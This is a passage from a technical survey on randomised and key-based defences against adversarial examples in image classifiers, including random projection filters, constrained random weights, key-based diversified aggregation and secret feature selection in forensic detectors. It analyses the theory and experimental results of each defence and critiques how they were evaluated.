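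The theorem explains less about RPF than it seems to. It assumes Gaussian inputs, which Dong and Xu justify by noting that batch normalisation usually precedes a convolution. But they put RPF in the first layer, which receives the image itself. The constants have no stated values, so the condition doesn't give a number of filters for any real network. The condition also sets only a minimum. A layer made up entirely of random filters would meet it most easily, but such a layer worked badly.

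Another problem is that the theorem compares two inputs under the same draw. It suggests that a classifier trained for one draw could do well with that draw, but RPF needs one set of later weights to work with all draws. The theorem also preserves the distance between an image and its adversarial version, so it is an argument about clean accuracy, and any robustness has to come from changing the filters between the attack and the decision.

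### Training with two draws

RPF builds that change into adversarial training. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw the random filters.
2. Generate adversarial examples with PGD, keeping these filters in place. On CIFAR-10, Dong and Xu used ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.
3. Draw the random filters again.
4. Compute the loss on the adversarial examples with the new filters, and update the trained weights.

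Two draws serve the whole batch of 128 images, although *Distributional Adversarial Loss* describes RPF as drawing new filters for each training example.

The attack is probably weaker than in ordinary adversarial training, because it targets a network with a different first layer from the one being trained. Training on weaker attacks usually reduces clean accuracy less. This may be why RPF has a clean accuracy of 83.79%, compared with 81.84% for the same network with ordinary adversarial training, since replacing three quarters of the first layer's filters with random ones seems unlikely to help by itself.

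Dong and Xu test RPF the same way they train it, with one draw for the attack and another for the decision. The tests therefore use the same kind of attack as the training, and neither includes an attacker who averages over many draws.

### How much randomness training can absorb

With 75% of the first layer's filters random, ResNet-18 kept 61.27% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. When Dong and Xu made all the filters in that layer random, the later layers had no dependable feature maps, and clean accuracy fell from 83.79% to 73.60%. The 16 filters that stay trained in the 75% setting can pass on at most 16 independent combinations of the 27 numbers in a patch, but clean accuracy was about ten percentage points higher with them. HyCAS also keeps learned convolutions alongside its random filters.

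Using random filters throughout the first block of layers was similarly harmful. Clean accuracy fell to 73.76% and accuracy under PGD fell to 53.80%, only slightly above the 52.16% of ordinary adversarial training. The extra randomness reduced robustness as well as clean accuracy because an image that the network mislabels without an attack is usually mislabelled under attack too.

Making only 10% of the first layer's filters random (six or seven filters) raised accuracy under PGD to 58.26%. That gave about two thirds of the improvement that came from making 75% of them random.

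RPF also worked less well in deeper layers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 64.38% with the random filters in the first layer, 63.57% in the second, 53.39% in the sixth and 48.06% in the fourteenth, which is almost the same as with no random filters (47.69%). Dong and Xu attribute this to the theorem, by which deeper layers need more random filters because they have more filters. However, they used 48 random filters in each layer they tested. In a standard ResNet-18, the sixth layer has 128 filters and the fourteenth has 512, so the random share fell from 75% in the first layer to 38% and then to 9%. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of depth from that of a smaller share. The earlier result suggests that depth matters as well, because making 10% of the first layer's filters random helped much more than a similar share did in the fourteenth. A random filter in the first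 layer disturbs every layer after it, while one in the fourteenth leaves most of the attacker's gradient path unchanged.

With the extra weight decay at 20 times its usual strength, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.04% to 64.38%. Dong and Xu see this as confirmation of their theorem, but another explanation is possible. In a standard ResNet-18, batch normalisation follows the first convolution and rescales each feature map, so shrinking a trained filter hardly changes what the later layers receive. It does affect how quickly the filter's direction can change during training.

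### Random filters compared with feature noise

Dong and Xu compared RPF with two simpler ways of disturbing the features. One adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, following Random Self-Ensemble. The other multiplies the features by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. They used ResNet-18 and the same adversarial training for all the defences. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under 20-step PGD, and under AutoAttack.

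| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 81.84% / 52.16% / 47.69% | 55.81% / 28.71% / 24.48% |
| Additive noise | 81.24% / 57.61% / 62.25% | 53.34% / 31.13% / 36.37% |
| Multiplicative noise | 83.16% / 59.49% / 63.78% | 54.52% / 32.58% / 38.13% |
| RPF | 83.79% / 61.27% / 64.38% | 56.88% / 37.37% / 42.88% |

RPF is the best in every column, but on CIFAR-10 its lead over multiplicative noise is less than two points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the lead is between two and five points. The comparison also gives RPF an advantage, because its figures are for the best settings that Dong and Xu found in their ablations, while they do not seem to have tuned the strengths of the two kinds of noise, which are round numbers. The additive noise in their comparison is five to ten times as strong as the noise Liu and colleagues used.

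AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD, and it lowers the accuracy of the adversarially trained network more. Yet all three random defences are more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, which suggests that AutoAttack was not working properly on them.

On larger networks, RPF reached 68.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.24% for adversarial training alone. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a perturbation limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 55.41% under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 39.19%. Increasing the number of steps to as many as 100 made almost no difference to the random defences on CIFAR-10, because the extra steps refine the attack against a random draw that the network will not use again. Accuracy fell from 78.73% at a limit of 2/255 to 24.53% at 20/255, so large perturbations can fool the network whatever the draw.

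### Constrained random weights

Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023), wanted training to choose the distribution of the random numbers, which RPF fixes in advance. Their method is called constrained trainable random weights (CTRW). Despite the name, its random weights are not filters. They are multipliers applied to the input of a layer, one per value:

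$$W_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\,\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Ordinary gradient descent trains the mean $\mu_i$ and the spread $\sigma_i$ along with the network's other weights, which is possible because all the randomness is in $\delta_i$. For example, if $\delta_i$ is 0.5, raising $\sigma_i$ by 0.1 raises the multiplier by 0.05. The training loop is otherwise the same as in RPF, with one draw for the attack and another for the update.

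Without constraints, training shrinks the spread almost to zero in most places, as it did with learned noise. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 54.59% accuracy under PGD, only about two points higher than with adversarial training alone. Ma and colleagues therefore derive lower and upper bounds on the sum of the spreads.

The lower bound is meant to make the attacker's gradient unreliable. The gradient passes back through the layer to the image, so it depends on the layer's multipliers. If the multipliers drawn for the attack, $W$, are very different from those drawn for the decision, $W'$, the gradient computed with one draw is a poor guide to the gradient with the other. Ma and colleagues measure how alike the two draws are by the cosine similarity between $W$ and $W'$, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

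The bound follows from a short calculation. For a given $W$, the inner product of $W$ and $W'$ is a Gaussian number. If its mean is $m$ and its standard deviation is $s$, it falls below a small threshold $t$ with probability $\Phi((t-m)/s)$. For this to be at least $\Phi(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is negative, the spread must satisfy

$$s\ge\frac{m-t}{|\alpha|}.$$

Ma and colleagues turn this into a condition on the sum of all the $\sigma_i$, and estimate that the required sum is at most $1/|\alpha|$. They chose $\alpha=-0.001$, which gives a lower bound of 1,000 for the sum. If the sum falls below this after an update, the algorithm raises all the $\sigma_i$.

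The upper bound protects clean accuracy. Convolution and normalisation are linear, so Ma and colleagues carry the random multipliers forward through the network as weighted sums of Gaussian numbers. The spread of the output then depends on the original $\sigma_i$, and the upper bound keeps that spread small enough that two runs on the same image give similar outputs. They estimate the bound at about 2,400 for their network.

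Neither derivation is very tight. With $\alpha=-0.001$, the lower bound should make the similarity fall below the threshold in at least 49.96% of pairs of draws. In the paper's test it did so in 45.6% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on CIFAR-100, presumably because the simplified condition is only approximate. The upper bound guarantees almost nothing. It guarantees only that the difference between two outputs stays below a small positive number with a probability barely above one half. This would happen at least half the time anyway, because the difference between two independent draws is equally likely to be positive or negative.

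The two aims also conflict. The lower bound's derivation assumes that the rest of the network receives nearly the same input in both runs. But multipliers with a cosine similarity near zero must have means that are small compared with their spreads, so many values change sign at random between runs. It is unclear how a network can respond to two such inputs in nearly the same way, let alone keep a clean accuracy of 83.69%.

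The experiments support the chosen range better than the lemmas do. Ma and colleagues fixed the sum of the spreads at various values, and accuracy under PGD rose from 54.59% at a sum of 1 to 67.72% at 1,024. The best value was 2,048, and both clean and robust accuracy fell above the upper bound. When training could adjust the spreads above the lower bound, accuracy under PGD was 69.48%, compared with 67.75% when they stayed at the bound. Most of the improvement therefore came from having enough randomness, and learning where to put it added less than two points, as in Learn2Perturb.

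Where the multipliers act matters much more:

| Position in the first convolutional layer | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| On the layer's input | 83.69% | 69.27% |
| On its output | 78.06% | 59.14% |
| On both | 72.69% | 49.52% |
| On the filters | 68.11% | 55.34% |

This seems to contradict Rakin and colleagues, who found that noise on the weights protected a network better than noise on its features. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues kept their other settings the same when they moved the multipliers, and a spread that suits an image may be far too large for 1,728 filter weights. Parametric Noise Injection, by contrast, scaled its noise to the weights, and the noise level set by training was very low.

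### Random filters in medical imaging

Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026), in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, used RPF in MAIL, a network that combines different kinds of medical images to diagnose several diseases. MAIL uses attention, which computes how much weight each feature should get. The robust version, Robust-MAIL, puts random filters into the convolutions and multiplies the attention weights by learned random noise.

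The researchers say they replaced only some of the filters because too many random ones add noise and make training difficult, which agrees with Dong and Xu's ablation. But they also write that in one part of the network they replaced all the filters in every convolutional layer. If so, the shortcut connections in MAIL's blocks may prevent these problems by carrying features around the random convolutions, much as the trained filters do in RPF.

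Their ablation separates the contributions of the filters and the attention noise. The table gives accuracy under attack on photographs of skin lesions and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening.

| Random parts | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.58% |
| Attention noise only | 48.27% | 73.39% |
| Random filters only | 60.65% | 82.24% |
| Both | 65.58% | 90.47% |

The attention noise added five to eight points to the accuracy achieved with the filters. The filters' own contribution is less clear, because the network in the first row may have lacked adversarial training as well as the random parts. Its accuracy of 0% is typical of networks without such training.

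Dhar and colleagues also put other defences into MAIL, including plain RPF and CTRW. Under AutoAttack, Robust-MAIL was ahead on all six datasets, with 78.6% on skin lesions compared with 68.9% for RPF and 62.7% for CTRW. RPF beat CTRW on four of the six, whereas CTRW had beaten RPF on all four datasets in the HyCAS comparison. Their ranking evidently depends on the network and the data.

These attacks were weak. The researchers generated the AutoAttack examples on a different network, a ResNet-101, and then tried them on Robust-MAIL. For PGD, they list a step size of 10/255 and a limit of 4/255. At that size, each step moves almost every pixel to one end of its permitted range, so the attack cannot make small corrections. Their tables also omit Robust-MAIL's clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much the randomness lowers accuracy from the 99.4% that undefended MAIL achieves on the skin lesion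 images.

### Random choice among stored components

A defender can store several versions of a component and pick one at random in each run, instead of generating new weights. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) divides a network into blocks and stores several versions of each, called channels. For each image, a random switch chooses one channel per block. Three blocks with five channels each give 125 possible networks, but the defender stores only as many weights as five networks have.

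Hierarchical random switching trains its channels from the bottom up so that they work together in any combination. If a defender trained five networks separately and mixed their blocks, the result would be useless, because feature map 7 might respond to edges in one network and to green patches in another. Instead, the defender first trains several complete networks from different starting weights, keeps only the first block of each as a channel, and freezes its weights. Next, with the first block switching at random among these channels, the defender trains several versions of the remaining layers and keeps the second block of each. The process continues to the last block. Each new channel learns to work with every channel below it, just as the later layers in RPF learn to work with any draw of the filters.

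Because the set of channels is finite, an attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient for all 125 networks and average them exactly, whereas an attacker on RPF can only sample. Adding blocks or channels makes the exact average harder to calculate, but the attacker can then sample, as with RPF.

Random normalisation aggregation, introduced by Dong and colleagues in 2022, randomly chooses the type of normalisation at each normalisation layer. Normalisation can use the mean and variance of a whole batch, of one image, or of a group of feature maps, and each type gives the later layers slightly different values. With two types to choose from at each of 20 layers, there would be about a million possible networks, all with the same convolution filters. The filters learn to work with the different types because the choice keeps changing during training. As in RPF, the attack uses one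 random choice and the network uses another.

Ma and colleagues report that this method kept 63.34% accuracy under PGD and 67.88% under AutoAttack with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture, RPF kept 63.71% and 68.71%. Two different sources of randomness gave almost the same protection, which suggests that RPF's robustness does not come from preserving distances.

More likely, these scores depend on how much two random draws differ. Dong and Xu also tested randomly varying the network's numerical precision. Changing the rounding alters a network very little, so an attack at one precision should work at another. This method kept 53.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, hardly more than adversarial training alone. CTRW, whose multipliers are nearly unrelated from run to run, kept about 74%. If this is right, the scores measure how badly an attack transfers between draws rather than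 how hard the network is to attack.

Ma and colleagues list additive noise at 62.36% under PGD and 58.47% under AutoAttack, but Dong and Xu's table gives 62.36% for the one-step gradient attack, 58.47% for PGD and 60.55% for AutoAttack.

### Fixed filters and a majority vote

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* tests whether the filters need to change while the classifier is in use. It begins with a general method for removing a classifier's randomness, which draws the random values $t$ times in advance, reuses those draws for every input, and answers with their majority vote.

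The argument for this concerns one image and all its permitted perturbed versions. Suppose that, for each version, a random draw gives the wrong label with probability at most $\tfrac12-\eta$. A vote over $t$ draws then gets any one version wrong with probability at most $e^{-2\eta^2t}$. If $A$ is the number of versions, the probability that the vote gets even one of them wrong is at most $A\,e^{-2\eta^2t}$. With enough draws this becomes tiny, and a single fixed set of draws protects the image against every permitted attack. The theorem asks for

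$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{A}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can take up to 17 levels under a perturbation limit of 8/255, so $A$ is about $17^{3072}$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the theorem requires 87 million draws. The inequality in its proof requires far fewer, but still more than 400,000.

The researchers made 11 draws of random filters for the first layer of a ResNet-18, with the same 75% share as Dong and Xu, and trained a separate network on each draw with those filters fixed. The theorem applies to one trained network that votes over several draws, so it does not cover this set-up, whatever the number of draws. They compared the 11 networks with one RPF network that voted over 30 fresh draws.

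| CIFAR-10 test | 11 networks with fixed filters | One network, 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.03% | 85.80% |
| One-step gradient attack | 66.00% | 64.52% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.02% | 62.49% |
| AutoAttack | 66.96% | 65.91% |

The fixed filters did slightly better on every test. Taken at face value, this result means a defender does not need new randomness each time the classifier runs, and can use a classifier that always gives the same image the same label. That would be useful in medicine, for example, where two different answers for one scan would be hard to justify.

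However, the comparison does not show that fixing the filters caused the improvement. A vote among 11 separately trained networks usually gives better results than a vote among repeated runs of one network, and it requires 11 times as much training compute and storage. A fairer test would include 11 ordinary adversarially trained networks and 11 RPF networks that draw fresh filters.

The robust accuracy of the fixed networks is also suspiciously high. Once its filters are fixed, each network is an ordinary deterministic one, except that training leaves 48 filters unchanged. Dong and Xu's adversarially trained ResNet-18, also deterministic, kept 47.69% under AutoAttack. A vote among 11 such networks should help, but a gain of 19 points is very large if the white-box attack targeted the complete vote. The paper reports its attack settings but not whether the attacker computed gradients through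 all 11 networks. If the attack targeted only one network, it would be a transferred attack on the other ten.

A network can score this high simply because the attack was computed on a different network. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64.2% accuracy against attacks computed on an independently trained copy. The RPF network and the vote scored in the same range, and their attackers may also have worked on a different network from the one being tested. When filters are freshly drawn, the attacker can't avoid this mismatch in any single run but can average over many draws. The mismatch also arises with fixed filters, but only while the attacker doesn't know them.

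## Fixed randomness chosen by a secret key

If a defender fixes the random values in advance, the protection depends on keeping them secret. A keyed defence derives them from a secret key, so the classifier has only one draw to deal with and can be prepared for it thoroughly. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues argue in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* that a classifier trained on changing draws is prepared only for the average draw and may do badly on a particular one.

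### Shuffled pixels

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) introduced this group's first keyed defence. The defender shuffles the pixels of every image in the same secret way and trains a classifier on the shuffled images. The key is the choice of shuffle, and a CIFAR-10 image, with 1,024 pixels, has more than $10^{2639}$ possible shuffles. The paper did not try to protect against an attacker who knows the key.

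Shuffling destroys no information, since anyone with the key can put the pixels back in order, and it leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. Even so, Taran and colleagues found that shuffling lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 53.0%. The loss was much smaller on MNIST (from 99% to 97.2%) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing (from 92.5% to 88.6%). They then trained 25 classifiers, each with its own key, and added up their outputs. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 61.0%.

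A convolutional filter combines neighbouring pixels, but after shuffling, a pixel's neighbours come from unrelated parts of the picture. The architecture is therefore unsuited to shuffled images, even though the classifier was trained only on images shuffled with the same key.

This result limits the claim in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* that a known perturbation only moves all the classes together and so leaves separable classes separable. Shuffled classes are just as separable as the originals, but a particular network may not be able to learn to separate them.

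### Key-based diversified aggregation

Taran and colleagues next looked for a keyed change that leaves local patterns intact, and found one in the discrete cosine transform (DCT), where each coefficient gives the strength of a wave pattern at one frequency. Flipping a coefficient's sign swaps the light and dark parts of its pattern. Random flips across all the coefficients lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling the pixels did, but flips in a limited block of frequencies barely lowered it.

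Key-based diversified aggregation (KDA) builds on this. Of its four blocks of coefficients, one holds the low frequencies, which KDA never changes. The other three hold finer vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail. KDA labels an image as follows:

1. A filter compares each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 window around it. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the pixel with the window's mean.
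2. For each classifier, KDA computes the DCT, flips signs in one of the three finer blocks according to that classifier's key, and converts the result back into an image.
3. Each classifier, which trained only on images with its own flips, gives a probability for every label.
4. KDA adds up the probabilities and chooses the label with the highest total.

With one, two or three keys per block, this requires three, six or nine classifiers, and training takes correspondingly longer. The defender can also use another key to choose which classifiers vote.

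KDA randomises the input, not the features, because the flips happen before the image reaches the network. The reasoning about keys also applies to features, though, since the layers after a keyed step receive the altered features as their input.

### What training does with a known change

Suppose the key is a fixed pattern $k$ that the defender adds to every image, and the first layer is fully connected, with weights $A$ and bias $b$. The layer computes

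$$A(x+k)+b=Ax+(b+Ak).$$

This is what an ordinary layer with the bias $b+Ak$ would compute for the original image. Training can therefore absorb the pattern into the bias, just as the two-feature classifier absorbed a fixed shift by moving its threshold. The network can represent exactly the same functions with the key as without it.

Sign flipping is a reflection $T$ rather than an offset, because the change it makes varies between images. A coefficient of 5 becomes −5, a change of −10, while a coefficient of −2 in another image becomes 2, a change of +4. Reflections preserve distances, and a fully connected layer with weights $A$ can absorb one as easily as an offset because $A(Tx)=(AT)x$. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, $AT$ has the same distribution as $A$, and under plain gradient descent $AT$ changes exactly as an ordinary network's weights would. The keyed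 network is therefore equivalent to an ordinary network that started from different random weights.

The same is true if the defender uses a key to shuffle the order of the feature maps between two convolutional layers and then trains from scratch. The next layer has a separate set of weights for each incoming map, so it learns the same weights in a different order. Shuffling the positions within a map would have a different effect, because convolutional filters depend on which values are neighbours. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) applies keyed defences to patch embeddings, the vectors that vision transformers compute from small squares of an image. If the layer that receives this vector is fully connected and trained from scratch, it can also learn the same weights in a different order when the vector's entries are shuffled in a fixed way.

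KDA's networks are convolutional, and a small filter cannot compensate for sign flips that affect the whole image. Even a fixed pattern $k$ is hard to compensate for, because a convolutional layer has one bias per feature map and the pattern's effect varies across the image. A key can therefore push a convolutional network towards different features and perhaps different weaknesses, and any protection has to come from these differences.

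The number of possible keys is a poor measure of the defence's security. A block of 256 signs has $2^{256}$ keys, far too many to guess, but an attacker doesn't need the key if one adversarial example works for most keys. Apart from the pixels that the filter replaces, KDA passes a perturbation confined to the low frequencies unaltered to all nine classifiers, whatever the keys, and a perturbation confined to one of the finer blocks unaltered to six of them.

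### Attacks from an ordinary network

*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* tests KDA in three settings, each on 1,000 images. In the first, the attacker has the same training data and architecture as the defender but trains a single ordinary network, generates adversarial examples against it, and tries them on KDA. As a control, the defender also trains a second ordinary, undefended network from different starting weights.

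The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two versions of the C&W attack, one that keeps the total change small ($\ell_2$) and one that keeps the largest change to any pixel small ($\ell_\infty$). The row for deleted blocks comes from a simpler defence in Taran and colleagues' earlier paper. That defence sets one of the three finer blocks to zero for each classifier. The choice of blocks was fixed, so there was no secret key.

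| Classifier | Clean | C&W $\ell_2$ | C&W $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own network | 79.0% | 0% | 0% |
| One ordinary network, retrained | 79.4% | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Three networks, one block deleted for each | 78.9% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Three keyed networks (KDA) | 78.8% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Nine keyed networks (KDA) | 80.5% | 79.0% | 78.8% |

Nearly all of the apparent protection comes from retraining. The attack reduces the accuracy of the network it was designed for to 0%, but a separately trained network of the same design, with no defence, still labels about 75% of the attacked images correctly. Using nine keyed networks adds four percentage points. Some of that gain must come from having nine networks vote, but the comparison doesn't include a vote among nine ordinary networks, which would show how much. With three networks, secret sign flips did better than deleting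 publicly known blocks by less than one percentage point, or fewer than about ten images.

The attack probably transferred badly because its margin $\kappa$ was zero, so it stopped at the decision boundary. The same setting had also made Learn2Perturb look stronger than it was. An attacker who expects an unknown network would use a larger margin or, as Ge and colleagues did, look for examples that fool several substitutes at once.

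The same paper also tested PGD, but the attack was weak even against its target, an ordinary ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 82.1%. Rakin and colleagues' PGD attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. KDA kept 90.3% accuracy with nine networks, but this is very little evidence that it resists PGD.

### Attacks from a keyed copy, and direct attacks

In the second setting, the attacker copies the whole defence and trains it with other keys. This test matters most for a keyed defence, because the attacker lacks only the secret key and the trained weights. But the only attack tested in this setting was OnePixel, which changes one, three or five pixels of an image without using gradients. It starts with many candidate changes and repeatedly combines the more successful ones. Adversarial examples from the copy lowered KDA's accuracy by at most half a point.

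In the third setting, the attacker runs the same attack directly on the defended system and sees only its answers. With five pixels changed, the accuracy of an ordinary VGG-16 network fell from 89.3% to 21.0%, while that of KDA with nine VGG-16 networks went from 91.1% to 90.9%. For ResNet-18, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 40.3%, while KDA's stayed at 92.2%.

These differences are large, but the keys may contribute little to them. OnePixel makes a few pixels stand out sharply from their surroundings, and KDA's filter removes such pixels. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) introduced the filter for this purpose in *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering*, but neither that paper nor the later one reports results for the filter alone.

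A version of the C&W attack that changes as few pixels as possible ($\ell_0$) provides some indirect evidence. On MNIST, nine keyed networks without the filter kept 82.4% accuracy against it, and nine with the filter kept 93.2%. The single retrained network, with neither keys nor filter, kept 85.8%. So without the filter, the keys and the vote did worse against this attack than no defence.

None of the three settings includes a strong gradient attack on a keyed copy, though one would be straightforward to run. The attacker chooses the copy's keys, so they can compute gradients through the sign flips. They can also train several copies with different keys and look for a perturbation that fools them all.

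### Secret features in image forensics

A version of this idea for features comes from image forensics. A forensic detector uses faint statistical traces to decide whether someone has manipulated an image, for example by resizing or smoothing it. The attacker wants a manipulated image to pass as an original. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, proposed that the detector use only a secret random subset of the available features. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data, the type of detector and the full list of features, but cannot submit images to the detector to learn which features it uses.

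Their theory models the $n$ features of an image as a Gaussian vector $v$ with mean $u$ for manipulated images, mean $-u$ for originals, and covariance $\Sigma$ for both. The best detector computes $w^\top v$ with $w=\Sigma^{-1}u$ and reports a manipulation if the result is positive. Its accuracy is $\Phi(z)$, where $z=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}$. A detector that uses only a subset of the features has accuracy $\Phi(\sqrt{\eta}\,z)$, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the subset gets smaller.

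The attacker targets the detector that uses every feature, and moves $v$ straight towards its decision boundary. A strength of $\alpha=1$ takes the features exactly to the boundary, and $\alpha=2$ takes them equally far past it. If the features are independent and have the same variance, the detector with the secret subset still recognises an attacked image with probability $\Phi(z_{\text{att}})$, where

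$$z_{\text{att}}=\frac{z\,(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{1/\eta+\alpha^2-2\alpha}}.$$

With $n=300$ equally informative features and $z=4$, as in one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a detector that uses 30 secret features has a clean accuracy of 89.7%. An attack with $\alpha=1.2$ fools it 60% of the time, but fools the full detector almost always. With $\alpha=2$, the attack succeeds against the 30-feature detector 89.7% of the time, so secrecy helps very little. The attack shifts every feature in the attacker's favour, so any subset contains features that have already been shifted. If an attack goes past the boundary, even using a single secret feature cannot bring its success rate below 50% in this model.

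### Why correlated features help the defender

When features are correlated, the full detector can give a feature a negative weight even though manipulated images have higher values of it. Suppose there are two features with $u=(1,\,0.5)$, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The detector then gives them weights of about 2.89 and −2.11. The second weight is negative because the detector mainly uses that feature to cancel noise in the first.

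To evade this detector, the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second. This moves an average manipulated image from $(1,\,0.5)$ to $(0.58,\,0.80)$, which is on the full detector's boundary. A detector that secretly uses only the first feature still reports a manipulation, because that feature is still positive. One that uses only the second reports it with more confidence than before. Doubling the strength of the attack moves the image to $(0.17,\,1.11)$, which both single-feature detectors still classify as manipulated.

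Chen and colleagues call this an angle mismatch. In their simulations with correlated features of similar variance, the attack on a small subset pointed in almost entirely the wrong direction, and making it stronger barely helped. But very small subsets were a poor choice because the detector no longer worked even without an attack.

The mismatch depends on the attacker continuing to target the full detector. In the example, an attacker who suspects a secret subset can move both features to zero, which puts the image on the boundary of every such detector, and then slightly further, which fools them all. This needs a change about 2.2 times as large as the attack on the full detector, so the secret makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

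In their experiments on real images, Chen and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. They trained detectors for median filtering, a kind of smoothing, and adaptive histogram equalisation, which increases local contrast. The 686 features count how often particular differences in brightness occur between neighbouring pixels. Attacks on the features and on the pixels defeated the detectors that used all the features on every test image. When the detectors used secret subsets of the features, an attack had to be considerably stronger to succeed, and accuracy on unattacked images barely fell.

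### Secret subsets of a network's features

Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*, tested the idea on features learned by a network. They trained a convolutional network to detect a manipulation, kept its convolutional layers, and flattened the output of the last one into a vector. They then used a key to select some of the entries and trained a new detector on those alone. The new detector was either a retrained copy of the network's fully connected layers or a support vector machine.

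The experiments used two networks, with 1,728 and 3,200 features, and three manipulations: resizing, median filtering and adaptive histogram equalisation. For each subset size from 5 upwards, they repeated the training with 50 random subsets. The attacker did not know about the defence and targeted the original network, where the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time.

The table shows five of the results for the retrained fully connected layers. The first figure in each cell is clean accuracy, and the second is the share of attacked images that the detector still recognised as manipulated. FGSM here is a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method, and L-BFGS is an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the decision.

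| Task, network and attack | All features | 30 secret features |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, 1,728 features, FGSM | 98.0% / 0.6% | 97.0% / 43.4% |
| Histogram equalisation, 1,728 features, L-BFGS | 80.5% / 35.1% | 80.1% / 64.7% |
| Median filtering, 1,728 features, L-BFGS | 99.0% / 39.7% | 96.8% / 56.1% |
| Median filtering, 1,728 features, PGD | 99.0% / 81.9% | 96.8% / 79.7% |
| Resizing, 3,200 features, PGD | 100% / 89.8% | 92.7% / 81.8% |

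A secret subset of features helped considerably against attacks that transferred well to the retrained detector with all its features, as in the first three rows, and it reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Learned features evidently overlap a great deal, since even five of the 1,728 gave 91.0% clean accuracy for resizing. Smaller subsets usually withstood these attacks better. With ten features, the detector recognised 55.7% of the images in the first row.

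In the last two rows, the attack had already failed against the detector with all the features. That detector had the same structure and features as the original network's final layers, and differed only in that Barni and colleagues had retrained it on part of the original data. Selecting a secret subset of the features then made the results slightly or clearly worse. The effect of retraining agrees with the control in the KDA experiments, where retraining alone also stopped most attacks.

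Changing the type of detector sometimes had a similar effect, but was not reliably safer. For resizing, a support vector machine with all 1,728 features recognised 31.0% of the images attacked with FGSM, compared with 0.6% for the retrained layers. For median filtering under PGD, it recognised only 29.6%, compared with 81.9% for the retrained layers.

The first row also shows how little the number of keys matters. There are more than $10^{64}$ ways to choose 30 features out of 1,728. The attacker didn't guess the selection, or even know that there was one, but still succeeded 57% of the time. Barni and colleagues suggest testing an attacker who knows about the selection and targets the average of many possible detectors, which should be even more successful.

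### If the key leaks

*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* acknowledges that an attacker with access to KDA's intermediate results can discover the keys. One image is enough, because the attacker can compare the DCT coefficients of the filtered image before and after the flips. A coefficient that changes from 4.2 to −4.2 has a minus sign in the key, and one that stays at 4.2 has a plus. The attacker can't determine the sign for a coefficient that is exactly zero, but can usually find it with another image.

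An attacker who has the keys and the trained weights can compute gradients through the whole system. The DCT and the sign flips are linear, so gradients pass through them. The filter's threshold interrupts the gradient, but the attacker can ignore the filter when computing gradients and include it when testing the result. KDA is then an ordinary white-box target, a fixed set of networks without adversarial training. The papers on KDA do not test this case. However, the C&W attack reduced a single network of this kind to 0% accuracy, and a vote among nine seems unlikely to add much protection.

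The weights need protection as well as the key. If an attacker has the weights but not the key, the correct signs are probably not hard to find. The network was trained with them, so its confidence in the right labels should rise as more of the signs are correct. The attacker can start with random signs, flip one at a time, and keep each flip that lowers the loss on the training images. This might take a few thousand trials, not $2^{256}$. A good encryption method prevents this kind of search, because a key with one wrong digit produces output as meaningless as a key with every digit wrong. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* leaves estimating the attacker's effort to future work.

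If the secret choice of features leaks, the defender can be worse off than with no defence. In Chen and colleagues' model, where features are independent and equally informative, the distance from an average manipulated image to the boundary is proportional to the square root of the number of features used. An attacker who knows which 30 of 300 features a detector uses can therefore fool it with about a third of the change needed to fool a detector that uses all 300.

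Replacing a leaked key also takes much more computation than changing a password, because each classifier works only with the key it was trained on. KDA with nine networks would need nine new training runs. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) applies a keyed defence to larger photographs and starts from an existing network, which should reduce the training needed for each new key. However, networks that start from the same pretrained weights may share more weaknesses, so an attack on a copy with one key could work better on a copy with another.

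## Randomness in the final decision

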